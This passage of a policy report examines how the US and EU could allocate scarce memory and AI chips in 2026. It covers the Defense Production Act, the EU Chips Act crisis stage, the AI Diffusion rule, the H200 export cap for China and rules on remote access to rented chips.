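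Title I is temporary, and Congress has recently renewed it for only months at a time. It lapsed for most of a year in 1990–91 and again in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Congress then extended it to January 2026, and later to 30 September. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moves the expiry to 11 December 2026. The division is part of a stopgap law that took effect in early September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

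If Title I lapses again, agencies cannot issue new rated contracts or add ratings to existing ones. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, a law firm's note on the 2025 lapse, argues that agencies can still place orders under contracts that already carried a rating. The protection from damages also survives. A lapse would therefore barely disturb existing military supply, but it would block any new programme for memory.

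A bill in Congress, the DPA Modernization Act, would renew the law until September 2031 and narrow it. The president could use Title I only during a national emergency he had declared, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The bill would also limit any control of a material's general distribution in the civilian market to one year, plus a single extension of up to 180 days (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). That maximum of about 18 months is shorter than the several years it takes to build a new memory factory. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, but no senator had introduced a matching bill by mid-August.

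### The European crisis stage

The EU's Chips Act of 2023 gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, a similar power to issue priority-rated orders, but only once the member states have activated a "crisis stage". In June 2026 the Commission proposed a replacement, *Chips Act 2.0* (2026). The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, still have to agree on it. Both versions define a crisis in almost identical words, according to *When Chips Run Short* (2026), a guide to the proposal by the law firm Freshfields.

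A crisis requires significant shortages caused by serious disruption to the chip supply chain or serious obstacles to trade. Those shortages must also prevent the supply, repair or maintenance of essential products, to the point of seriously harming a critical sector. The proposal's list of critical sectors includes energy, transport, banking, health, water, food, defence and digital infrastructure, but not consumer electronics.

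The process begins when a national authority warns the Commission. The Commission then calls a meeting of the European Semiconductor Board, a group of senior national officials, and assesses the evidence, which must be "concrete and reliable". If it finds a crisis, it asks the Council to activate the crisis stage. The Council decides by qualified majority, which normally means at least 15 of the 27 countries, together representing 65% of the EU's population. The crisis stage lasts up to 12 months, and the Council can renew it.

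During that time the Commission can order a company to make crisis-relevant products ahead of its other work. Under the 2023 Act, it can give such orders to factories with a special EU status and to companies that accepted the obligation in return for public money. The proposal would extend this power to more of the supply chain, including approved makers of equipment and materials, chip packagers and some designers. It would also cover "strategic projects", large cross-border ventures that the EU considers especially important.

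Only a critical sector or its suppliers can benefit, and only if they could not have avoided the shortage by taking precautions. As in the United States, the order overrides existing contracts, and the company owes its other customers nothing for the delay. The company can refuse if it is technically unable to fill the order or if doing so would threaten its survival.

A company that disobeys faces a penalty of up to 1.5% of its daily turnover for each working day. For a company with €10 billion in annual revenue, that is about €410,000 a day, or roughly €100 million over a year of 250 working days, which is about 1% of its revenue. When chips are selling at several times their usual price, paying the penalty might be cheaper than putting other buyers ahead of its best customers.

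The Council appears never to have activated the crisis stage. The Commission lists creating the crisis mechanism among the achievements of the 2023 Act, and the only test it describes is a 2025 simulation with member states. It also admits that "significant gaps" remain in the EU's ability to handle a chip supply crisis, and it plans to publish a crisis-management manual by mid-2027.

It is unclear whether the memory shortage would qualify. The factories are running at full capacity and trade in memory continues, so there has been no disruption in the ordinary sense. But neither version of the law defines "disruption", and the Commission might read it broadly. In arguing for the new Act, it names a persistent mismatch between supply and demand as one cause of recent disruptions, alongside the pandemic.

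The harm to critical sectors is harder to prove. Makers of network equipment and cars are paying more for memory, but higher costs do not mean they are unable to supply or repair essential products. The shortage probably does not meet the test on present evidence, but it could if hospitals were no longer able to get equipment or network operators ran out of spare parts.

Even then, priority might not go to the buyers that consumers would choose. The list of critical sectors follows an earlier EU directive, which counts cloud companies and data centres as digital infrastructure. A data centre operator short of memory might therefore be able to ask for priority, while a maker of cheap phones could not.

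### Orders stop at the border

Both laws depend on having factories within the government's jurisdiction, but most of the world's DRAM comes from South Korea, and much of the rest from Taiwan, Japan and China. None of the three large manufacturers makes DRAM in the EU. The Commission could still use another of its crisis powers, joint purchasing, to buy memory for several countries at once, as it did with COVID-19 vaccines. But it would have no priority over Samsung's other customers, and would be ordering later than many of them.

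The United States is hardly better placed. Neither Samsung nor SK Hynix makes memory chips there, and Micron makes less than 2% of its output in the country. Even if Micron supplied a quarter of the world's DRAM, its US factories would make only about half a percent of the total, so requisitioning all their chips would barely affect laptop prices.

Cars are a partial exception. Micron plans to expand its factory in Manassas, Virginia, which makes older types of memory that carmakers use heavily. Carmakers need little memory compared with makers of phones or servers. A rated order to Manassas might keep a car assembly line running, if the government could first show a connection with national defence.

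Because Micron is an American company, Washington could also press it to redirect chips from its factories in Taiwan and Japan. But the priority rules bind companies in the United States, and host governments might object to losing supplies for their own industries. For Korean factories, Washington has only a non-binding 2023 arrangement with Seoul that lets each country ask the other's companies to put its defence orders first.

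In September 2025, the Dutch government used an emergency law to take control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China responded by blocking exports from the company's Chinese plant, which packaged most of its chips, and carmakers in several countries ran short of parts. The Dutch government had legal authority over the head office but not over the chips finished in China. It suspended its order in November.

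### What the 2026 letters ask for

Between April and July 2026, politicians and trade groups sent the Trump administration four public letters about the memory shortage. None of the letters plainly asks for rationing, and none mentions the Defense Production Act, though people have tended to read them as a fight over rationing.

In April, the Office of Senator Bernie Moreno's *Moreno Calls to Restrict Sale of Memory Chips Abroad* (2026) announced that Moreno, an Ohio Republican, wanted to limit foreign sales of memory chips until US carmakers had all they needed. His letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick proposes no such limit. In it, he urges the department to "work with" Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix to supply the car industry fully, and says carmakers in Ohio were warning that production lines could stop as early as May.

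If Moreno did want an export ban, it would achieve little, because most of the memory the United States needs is already abroad. A US ban could stop only the small amount that leaves American factories, and Korea could retaliate with far greater effect.

On 3 June, nine associations wrote to Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The signatories included the cable industry's NCTA (2026), along with groups for rural broadband providers, medical device makers, carmakers and retailers. They asked the administration to consider seven measures:

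- help manufacturers expand faster in the United States and allied countries;
- use recent trade and investment deals to secure supply;
- make sure memory capacity "adequately serves all segments of the market";
- see whether programmes under the CHIPS Act, the US law that subsidises chip factories, could help;
- speed up approval for products that companies redesign around different memory;
- remove regulations that hold back new capacity;
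- monitor supply and demand closely.

Only the request about serving every segment of the market points towards allocation, and the associations don't explain how the government should achieve it. The request could mean an informal talk with Samsung, a condition on subsidies or a legal quota. The associations are probably being vague on purpose, since nine industries that all want more memory would struggle to agree on which should get it first.

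SEMI, a trade association for chipmakers and their suppliers, replied indirectly on 1 July with its own letter to four cabinet secretaries. *Demand-Driven Memory Chip Shortage and Recommended Federal Actions* (2026) warned that "interventions that distort pricing or capacity decisions" could prolong the problem. SEMI pointed out that memory makers were already using long-term agreements and reserving supply for critical sectors. It also expected the industry's spending on memory equipment for the most common wafer size to rise by 29% in 2026, to $52 billion.

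SEMI's members include companies that profit from the shortage and companies that sell equipment to them, so it unsurprisingly prefers tax breaks to controls. It urged the administration to work with Congress to extend a tax credit for chip factories beyond 2026, and to revise the credit's regulations to also cover chip design, materials and packaging. SEMI and the associations both want new capacity, help through trade agreements, less regulation and faster approval of redesigned medical devices. They mainly disagree over whether the government should influence who gets the memory that already exists.

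The temporary tax credits that SEMI suggested for consumers who buy more expensive electronics would probably backfire. When manufacturers cannot make more memory, helping people pay for it mostly lets sellers charge more. Much of the money would go to the memory makers, and the number of phones would hardly change.

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wrote to Lutnick on 22 July criticising the administration's industrial policy, but he did not ask the government to allocate anything (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party Democrats, 2026). He asked whether Commerce was delaying or changing CHIPS Act subsidies, including money promised to Samsung and SK Hynix, and whether it would let companies buy from Chinese memory makers such as CXMT. He also asked how it would respond to the trade groups' concern that the expansion of AI was raising consumer prices. He requested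 answers by 15 August.

Khanna's complaint about subsidies is less relevant to phones than it seems, because the two projects he cites as successes, an SK Hynix HBM plant in Indiana and Samsung processor factories in Texas, were not designed to make ordinary DRAM. His question about CXMT matters more, because Chinese DRAM is one of the few sources of extra supply that the big cloud companies have not already secured.

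The administration has used the Defense Production Act since the associations wrote, but for other goods. On 11 June, Trump signed a memorandum about limited production capacity for munitions, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. In October the administration said it would use the Act's funding to increase refinery output and lower fuel prices, though experts in CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* were sceptical of the plan. The administration is therefore willing to use the Act to lower consumer prices, but there is no public sign that it has done so for memory.

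The June memorandum does suggest another route, through voluntary agreements between companies. Its finding that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs" uses the same words as the part of the Act that allows such agreements. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron would normally risk prosecution as a cartel if they met to decide how much each would supply to phone makers. A government-approved agreement would give them a defence against antitrust claims.

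A voluntary agreement would suit the associations' request better than a rated order. Samsung and SK Hynix could take part without the US government needing any power over Korean factories, and the provision allowing such agreements stays in force even if Title I lapses. But an agreement would still have to serve defence or preparedness, and the manufacturers could refuse to join. Letting them discuss output together also creates an obvious risk of collusion when they are already earning record profits.

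### Asking for data first

The government faced a similar problem in 2021, when a chip shortage halted car factories. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo spent months trying to find out how companies were allocating their chips, and many refused to tell her. *White House weighs invoking defense law to get chip data* (Leonard, 2021) reported that Commerce then sent companies a voluntary questionnaire with a 45-day deadline. Raimondo warned that she might use the Defense Production Act if they did not answer.

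The shortage may have been smaller than it looked. Chipmakers suspected some customers of ordering two or three times what they needed and stockpiling the extra. Customers complained that suppliers delivered half of what they promised. If many buyers double their orders, total orders far exceed real demand, and a government that allocates chips according to those orders rewards the buyers who exaggerated most.

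More than 150 companies eventually responded, and Commerce never compelled any to do so. It reported in January 2022 that the typical chip buyer's stock of important chips had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five, which suggested that hoarding was not widespread. The exercise did not increase the supply of chips, but officials learned which types were scarcest.

A similar request would be useful for memory, because outside estimates of data centres' share are rough and the manufacturers know the real figures. A government could ask each manufacturer how many wafers and gigabytes go to each type of customer. It could also ask the largest buyers how much memory they hold in stock. Deposits and take-or-pay contracts have made exaggerated orders more expensive than they were in 2021, but a cloud company still has an incentive to reserve more than it can soon use.

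The legal power to demand information exists, at least over companies within a government's jurisdiction. Section 705 of the Act gives this power to the president, and Barack Obama used it in 2011 to make telecom companies disclose the foreign equipment in their networks. The EU proposal would let the Commission demand information after receiving a warning, before the Council declared a crisis. A company that gave an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer could be fined up to €300,000.

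### When too many orders have priority

A priority rating determines which orders are filled first, but it cannot ensure there is enough supply for every top-rated order. US officials ran into this problem early in the Second World War. Military orders were rated from A-1 down to A-10, and procurement officers had good reason to ask for A-1 because lower-rated orders might never be filled. So many orders received the top rating that officials divided it into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j. They later added AA and AAA ratings above those, but a growing number of orders began to receive the new ratings too.

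If a steel mill can make 100 tonnes and has top-rated orders for 150, the ratings no longer settle which orders it should fill first. Factories also needed several materials at once. One shipyard might get all its steel but no copper while another got copper but no steel, so neither could finish a ship.

The War Production Board replaced much of this system with the Controlled Materials Plan, which it announced in November 1942 and brought fully into force by mid-1943. The plan covered steel, copper and aluminium. Every quarter, the board estimated how much of each the country would have. The army, the navy and other agencies, including one that represented civilian needs, submitted their requirements. The board then gave each agency a fixed quantity, keeping the total within the expected supply. The agencies divided their allotments among contractors, who passed shares on to their own suppliers.

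This was rationing, and it worked better because the government now promised only steel that would exist. The government brought the plan back during the Korean War, under the Defense Production Act. BIS rules still allow the government to cap how much of a material can go to a particular use, or to make producers reserve capacity for rated orders.

Priority ratings for memory orders could lose their effect as more orders get them, as the wartime ratings did. They work now because few orders have them. If carmakers got one, hospitals and phone networks would have at least as good a claim, and so would federal contractors, whose difficulties the nine associations mention in their letter. AI developers could cite their military customers. Buyers have already claimed most of Micron's 2027 output, so a few new ratings would be enough for rated orders to start displacing one another as well as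 unrated orders.

A plan based on quantities would avoid that. In some ways memory would be easier to manage than steel, because only three companies make most of it. Officials would have to allot wafers instead of gigabytes, because HBM takes much more capacity per gigabyte than other DRAM. They would also need to choose between types of DRAM, because a carmaker cannot use a chip designed for a server.

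Officials allocating memory chips today would have much less information about who needed what than the War Production Board had during World War II. The US government was then buying a large part of what factories made and could work out its needs from its own plans for ships and aircraft. There is no comparable plan for how many cheap phones the world needs, or how much memory an AI developer should have. The Board also had authority over the American mills that made the steel, whereas officials today would need South Korea's agreement to allot most of the world's memory wafers.

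## Export licences and quotas

US export controls reach factories that US priority orders cannot. They cover many chips made in Taiwan because the manufacturers use American tools and software, so a Taiwanese chip bound for China may need a US export licence. But the US can use licensing only to block sales to foreign buyers, not to make a factory produce chips for anyone else.

### From a chip's score to a decision

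An exporter starts by scoring the chip. The score, total processing performance (TPP), dates from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The previous year's controls had depended partly on how fast chips could exchange data with one another, and Nvidia had responded by selling China versions with slower connections. TPP counts only arithmetic:

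TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × length of the numbers in bits

The formula multiplies by 2 because each step contains two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Nvidia's H200 performs about 989.5 trillion steps a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8, or about 15,832. It is half as fast on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same. The older H100 uses the same processor and therefore has the same TPP, even though the H200 has more and faster memory.

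A data-centre chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more needs a licence to go to China, and so do some slower ones. The exporter then classifies the destination and the buyer. The strictest treatment applies to Macau and to countries under a US arms embargo ("Country Group D:5"), which include China and Russia. The parent company's nationality matters as much as the delivery address, so a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese. The exporter also checks whether the buyer is on a government blacklist and whether the chips are for military use.

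Some sales need no licence. For others, BIS and the other agencies that review applications either weigh each case or start from a "presumption of denial", which usually means refusal. A licence covers a stated quantity, so officials can run a quota without publishing one by deciding how many chips to approve for each buyer.

Export licences ration high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the memory that AI developers want most. An AI chip's licence covers the HBM inside it, and since December 2024 HBM sold separately has also needed a licence for export to China. Ordinary DRAM for phones and laptops generally needs no licence.

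### The AI Diffusion rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote the most complete quota system yet for AI chips, but never applied it. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion rule, required a licence to export advanced chips almost anywhere in the world and set out who was exempt and who could obtain one.

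It sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies, such as Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, could buy almost without restriction. Embargoed countries such as China could expect to be refused. Around 150 others fell in between, each with a national allocation, according to *The Final Countdown* (Zipp, 2025), a shipping company's blog post. The default allocation was 790 million TPP per country, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), and governments that made satisfactory security commitments to the United States could get up to double that.

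Dividing 790 million by the H100's score of 15,832 gives about 49,900 H100-equivalents. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, likewise describes the cap as 50,000 GPUs. The other limits convert in the same way:

| Recipient | Limit | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Middle-tier country, by default | 790 million TPP for 2025–2027 | about 50,000 |
| Middle-tier country with a security agreement | up to 1,580 million TPP | about 100,000 |
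| Company with "national" approval | 5,064 million TPP in a host country by the end of 2027 | about 320,000 |
| Company with "universal" approval | 7% of its AI compute in any one middle-tier country, and 25% outside the allied countries altogether | depends on the company |
| Small buyer | 26.9 million TPP a year | about 1,700 |

Companies from the United States and the 18 allies could apply for universal approval, but American companies that held it had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States. Companies from anywhere except the embargoed countries could apply for national approval. Both approvals required strict security in the data centre.

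Chips that went to approved companies did not count towards the host country's total. In an example from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, every chip a company buys under a licence uses up part of the country's allocation until the company gains approval and receives an allocation of its own. An approved American cloud company that owned the equivalent of 2 million H100s could have placed 140,000 of them in Malaysia, almost three times the number available to all unapproved buyers there combined. The rule would therefore have limited the ownership of compute in middle-tier countries much more tightly than the amount located there.

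Small orders did not count towards the national allocation either, and this exemption would have spared universities and hospitals a licence application. But 30 buyers each taking the full 1,700 chips exempted per year would together have matched that allocation, so a government that wanted it to be an effective limit would have had to check whether small buyers were really separate.

The quotas were also small compared with what companies were about to build. By Sastry and colleagues' estimate for H100 clusters, 50,000 chips would draw about 62 megawatts. The first phase of OpenAI's Ohio campus should support nearly 70 times as much. Because the quotas were measured in TPP, each new generation of chips would have used them up faster. Nvidia's B200, which followed the H200, is rated at about 36,000 TPP, so the same 790 million TPP would have covered only 22,000 of them. BIS set no figures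 for later years, explaining that security needs and the industry were changing too fast.

*BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), a note by the law firm Wiley, reports that allied governments and American AI companies objected to the rule. Nvidia also opposed it, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025), as it would have limited the company's sales in most of the world. The allies objected partly because the rule gave them unequal status. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the top tier, so a cloud company in Poland would have faced a cap that a competitor in Germany did not.

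BIS dropped the rule in May 2025, 48 hours before companies had to comply with it, and called its requirements "burdensome", according to Kharon, a sanctions research firm. It told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement. The text stayed in the regulations for the next 18 months, and companies could not be sure which parts still reflected official policy. A new rule formally removed most of it on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS kept a licence exception for chip manufacturers and the worldwide reach over foreign-made chips.

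The national quotas failed politically before anyone could test them, mainly because they rationed friendly countries. There is therefore no evidence of how they would have worked, but the episode shows that a government can write such a system and calculate its limits in a common unit.

### Half of American volume for China

The next quota applied only to China and to a narrow group of chips. In December 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January by replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that meet its conditions.

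A chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Bandwidth is the speed at which data moves between the processor and its memory. It matters most when a model is generating answers, and TPP does not measure it. Nvidia's H20, an earlier chip made for China, had a TPP under 2,400 but memory almost as fast as the H200's. The H200 passes both of the new tests, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS seems to have set the TPP limit just above it. The B200 fails both tests.

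The exporter must also certify that sales to China will not delay any US customer's order for any of the exporter's advanced chips, "taking into account normal lead times", and will not divert factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for US users.

These conditions are hard to check because they concern what would have happened without the sale. If an American customer normally waits a year for delivery, an order that arrives after a year is not late, even if it could have arrived sooner had the exporter made nothing for China. BIS reserves the right to verify the claims by any method, but to do so properly it would need Nvidia's order book and TSMC's production schedule.

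The numerical cap is easier to check. An exporter's shipments of a chip to China and Macau, measured in TPP, may not exceed 50% of what it has shipped of the same chip to customers in the United States. If Nvidia had shipped 1 million H200s to American customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China. China could therefore get at most a third of the chips shipped to the two countries. The rule does not limit sales to other countries, so the American share of total supply could fall below half, although Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets the cap as ensuring that at least half of the supply serves the US market.

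The cap is also based on every American shipment since the chip first went on sale, so an H200 delivered in Texas in 2024 increases the number that China may have in 2026. The allowance is largest for older models that American customers have already bought in bulk. This suits a policy of keeping China a generation behind, but it does little to protect American buyers during a shortage because the cap does not depend on their current waiting times.

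The Chinese buyer must also screen its customers, keep the chips physically secure and stop military users from reaching them over the internet. The exporter must list any cloud customers from China and seven other places, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. An independent laboratory in the United States must confirm each shipment's performance, though it may test a sample from each batch.

BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year and estimated they would add 28.3 hours of paperwork in total, or 17 minutes each. Seventeen minutes is implausibly short for a filing that covers production capacity, customer screening and building security. Morgan Lewis expects exporters to need new systems for tracking sales, written assurances from factories and extra time for the laboratory.

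Trump also imposed a 25% tariff the day before the rule took effect. It applies to imported chips in the same performance range but exempts those for use in American data centres, research, start-ups and consumer products, so in effect it taxes chips that are only passing through the country. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but this is a tax on imports. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the rule allows only exports that leave from the United States after testing there, so each licensed chip has to enter the country and become taxable. Chips sent directly from Taiwan to China still face the presumption of denial.

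### What Commerce approved and what China received

The US government normally keeps export licensing records confidential, but the House Foreign Affairs Committee released some in November 2026. Its chairman, Brian Mast, described the release as the most detailed disclosure since Congress passed the current export control law in 2018. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), companies asked to send more than 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and the Commerce Department approved about 879,000, or roughly one in four.

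The records do not show why the other three-quarters were not approved. The 50% cap might be part of the reason. If all 3.4 million chips had been H200s, Nvidia would have needed American sales of 6.8 million under the cap. Even the approved number would have required about 1.76 million, though some of the chips were AMD's.

Tencent received approval for 150,000 chips, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, and together they account for 31% of the total. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called this "astonishing" and doubted that Commerce had reviewed the applications seriously. However, some of the buyers joined the list only after Commerce had approved their licences, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The Information's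 *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* does support his wider suspicion, citing three people who said Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed staff to speed up approvals. Commerce replied that its rule imposes significant additional security requirements.

Far fewer chips arrived than Commerce approved. Reuters found in May that about ten Chinese companies had permission to buy the H200 but none had received any. Kessler testified to Congress in July that exports so far had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Several large internet companies later obtained about 10,000 chips each.

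Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, gave no reason. US permission alone was not enough, because China was restricting imports at the same time. If the customs value matched the sale price, the tariff on that quarter's chips would have raised about $600 million.

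The same report describes about 600,000 H200s in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting Beijing's approval. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales of $2.4 billion, which would come to $4,000 per chip, a small fraction of an H200's price. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stored chips as sales to China, or the estimate is too high.

Hong Kong may have been a convenient place to leave the chips. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that the US allowed each Chinese company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. The committee's figure for Tencent is higher, but it includes subsidiaries. US controls count Hong Kong as part of China, so chips there could meet both this requirement and the American condition that they go to China.

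If even half of the reported stock exists, licensing has left hundreds of thousands of AI chips idle, even though TSMC and the memory makers used scarce capacity to produce them. An American quota had set aside a share for China but had no provision for releasing the unused part to other buyers.

### Licences for rented chips

A Chinese company can also rent chips in a third country. For years, BIS held that this was not an export, since no hardware or software crossed a border. It took that position in 2009 and repeated it in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, another note by Wiley. The rule BIS released on 16 November 2026 considerably restricts such rentals.

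Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know that it will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or another embargoed country. This limit equals about 760 H100-equivalents, or 333 B200s, which would fit in five cabinets. The limit is less than half of what the AI Diffusion rule would have let a small buyer import each year without a licence. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by spreading a Chinese customer's work across several linked buildings.

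Under the rule, a data centre that imported chips for European customers would also need a licence before letting a large Chinese customer use them. Operators that already serve such Chinese customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, notes an exemption for systems that recommend products in online shops and posts on social media.

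A second part of the rule revives a small piece of the country tiers. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion, the movement of hardware to a buyer or use that the rules do not allow. There is no published quota for any of the five. Companies with American parents are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports, so the same H200 can now face very different treatment:

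| Buyer of an H200 | Treatment in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| German company, for a data centre in Germany | generally no licence |
| American company, for a data centre in Malaysia | no licence, but monthly reports |
| Malaysian company, for a data centre in Malaysia | licence needed |
| Chinese company, for use in China, shipped from the United States | case-by-case review under the 50% cap |
| Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore | presumption of denial |
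| Any data centre that will rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies | licence needed |

The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones in five growing markets, much as universal approval would have done under the AI Diffusion rule. A Malaysian company must wait for Washington's decision, while its American competitor can order at once. The US government may accept this as a way to keep control over the chips, but the security rule then also acts as a trade preference.

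The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the writing of the rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which is unusual for a technical regulation. The rule may well change, since the public can comment until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster considers the 12 million TPP threshold and the treatment of linked data centres the points most worth contesting. It also considers some of the rule's claims about the legality of past rentals open to challenge.

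### First claim for American buyers

Under existing rules, officials decide which foreign customers may buy. Some members of Congress also want American customers to be served first. The best-known proposal, the GAIN AI Act, would make a chipmaker offer its advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China or another country of concern. An exporter with unfilled American orders could not get a licence.

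The Senate attached the proposal to its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, but Congress left it out of the final law that December. Nvidia had argued that the proposal addressed a nonexistent problem, because the company never deprived American customers to serve others, and that it would restrict competition worldwide. Congress does not appear to have passed the proposal since.

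BIS adopted much of the idea anyway, in the supply certificate it requires for H200 exports. But BIS can change its own rule at any time, while only Congress could repeal a law. Mast has separately sought a law that would require licences for exports of certain AI chips. His committee approved that bill by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, despite opposition from within the White House, according to Roll Call (2026). He told an industry conference that American and allied companies should receive the best technology first, MeriTalk reported.

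Giving American customers first claim on chips barely restricts exporters when supply is plentiful, because they can serve everyone. In a shortage it works almost like an export ban, since a strict reading of the certificate would block every sale to China that used new production as long as any American customer was waiting. Commerce still approved 879,000 chips, so it must have read the certificate loosely or accepted that the H200s would come from stock or from capacity that American customers did not need.

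John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, raised a further problem with memory. In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, published in January (House Select Committee on China, 2026), he welcomed the certificate but questioned whether any exporter could truthfully sign it. The H200 and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which American companies want, both use a type of HBM called HBM3E. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s, and Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock. The remaining 1.3 million would need new HBM3E when all three big memory makers were short of supply.

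The figures support his reasoning. A B300, one of the Blackwell chips, carries about twice as much HBM as an H200, so the memory for 1.3 million H200s would equip about 636,000 B300s. At the 3-to-1 trade ratio, the wafers used to make memory for all 2 million H200s could have provided 16 GB each for more than 50 million laptops, about a fifth of the PCs that IDC expects manufacturers to ship in 2026.

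But Commerce approved far fewer than 2 million chips by May, and only some of the approved chips seem to have reached customers. Nvidia's existing stock could have covered about four-fifths of the approvals. American buyers therefore probably lost much less HBM than Moolenaar feared, unless Nvidia made many new H200s expecting to sell them.

The certificate's clause on diverted capacity also seems to exclude HBM. The clause refers to "foundry" capacity, and a foundry makes chips to other companies' designs, as TSMC does, while Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron design and make their own memory. A memory shortage would matter only under the other clause, and only if it delayed an American order. BIS could protect American buyers' access to HBM by adding memory to the list of things an exporter must not divert.

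Moolenaar asked for a briefing on how much HBM3E was available and how this affected approvals. He was concerned for American companies that buy AI chips. The change he wanted would not help phone makers, because the HBM would go into an AI chip in Virginia instead of one in Shenzhen.

### Chinese memory for American devices

Six months later, Moolenaar also sought to block purchases of ordinary memory from China. Apple and other American technology companies wanted to buy from Chinese manufacturers, the most important of which are CXMT, which makes DRAM, and YMTC, which makes flash storage. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Whitesides to Secretary Lutnick* (2026) sets out the objections that he and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, raised in July. They acknowledged that the success of American AI had contributed to the memory shortage, but urged Lutnick not to authorise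 the purchases.

The "ban" on Chinese memory in the committee's headline is a set of separate restrictions. YMTC is on the Entity List, a blacklist of foreign organisations that companies need a licence to supply with American technology. This limits what YMTC can buy but does not by itself stop anyone from buying its chips. CXMT is on the Pentagon's list of alleged military companies, which mainly affects defence contracts. From December 2027, a separate law will stop federal agencies from buying electronics that contain either company's chips. Since 2022, export controls on chipmaking machines have also made it harder for both companies to produce advanced memory.

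Moolenaar and Whitesides wanted to go further and asked Commerce to tighten restrictions on YMTC and start a formal review to put CXMT on the Entity List. They also wanted a ban on Chinese memory in AI systems, data centres, federal computers and critical infrastructure, and a joint effort with South Korea, Japan and the EU to keep the two companies out of allied supply chains.

They gave two reasons. First, they believe that the leading Chinese memory makers are closely tied to the armed forces, and that every purchase therefore helps pay for technology the army needs. Second, they expect China to flood the market with subsidised chips to destroy its competitors' profits and then dominate the industry.

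Cheaper Chinese DRAM is unlikely to threaten Micron's survival at present, because the company's margins are so high that prices would have to fall a very long way first. The commercial danger could become serious around 2028, when new factories in several countries start producing in volume. If prices collapsed then, as they have after earlier booms, subsidised manufacturers would find it easiest to stay in business, and the American factories now under construction might struggle.

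Allowing American device makers to buy from CXMT would give them another source of DRAM, but the benefit to consumers may be small. All the manufacturers outside the big three together make less than a tenth of the world's supply. If CXMT, like its competitors, is already selling everything it can make, a sale to Apple takes memory from another customer. That customer might well be a Chinese maker of cheap phones, the product the shortage has hurt most. Apple can outbid such a company, so allowing the purchases could move memory from $150 phones to $1,000 ones.

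The effect over several years could be larger. Orders from Apple would give CXMT the money and confidence to expand, as long-term contracts have done for Micron. Export controls on machinery, however, limit how much memory CXMT can add and how advanced it can be. These controls probably cost consumers more than any restriction on who may buy the finished chips, because they reduce total supply instead of changing who receives it. Neither Moolenaar's letter nor the trade groups' appeal in June includes an estimate of that loss.

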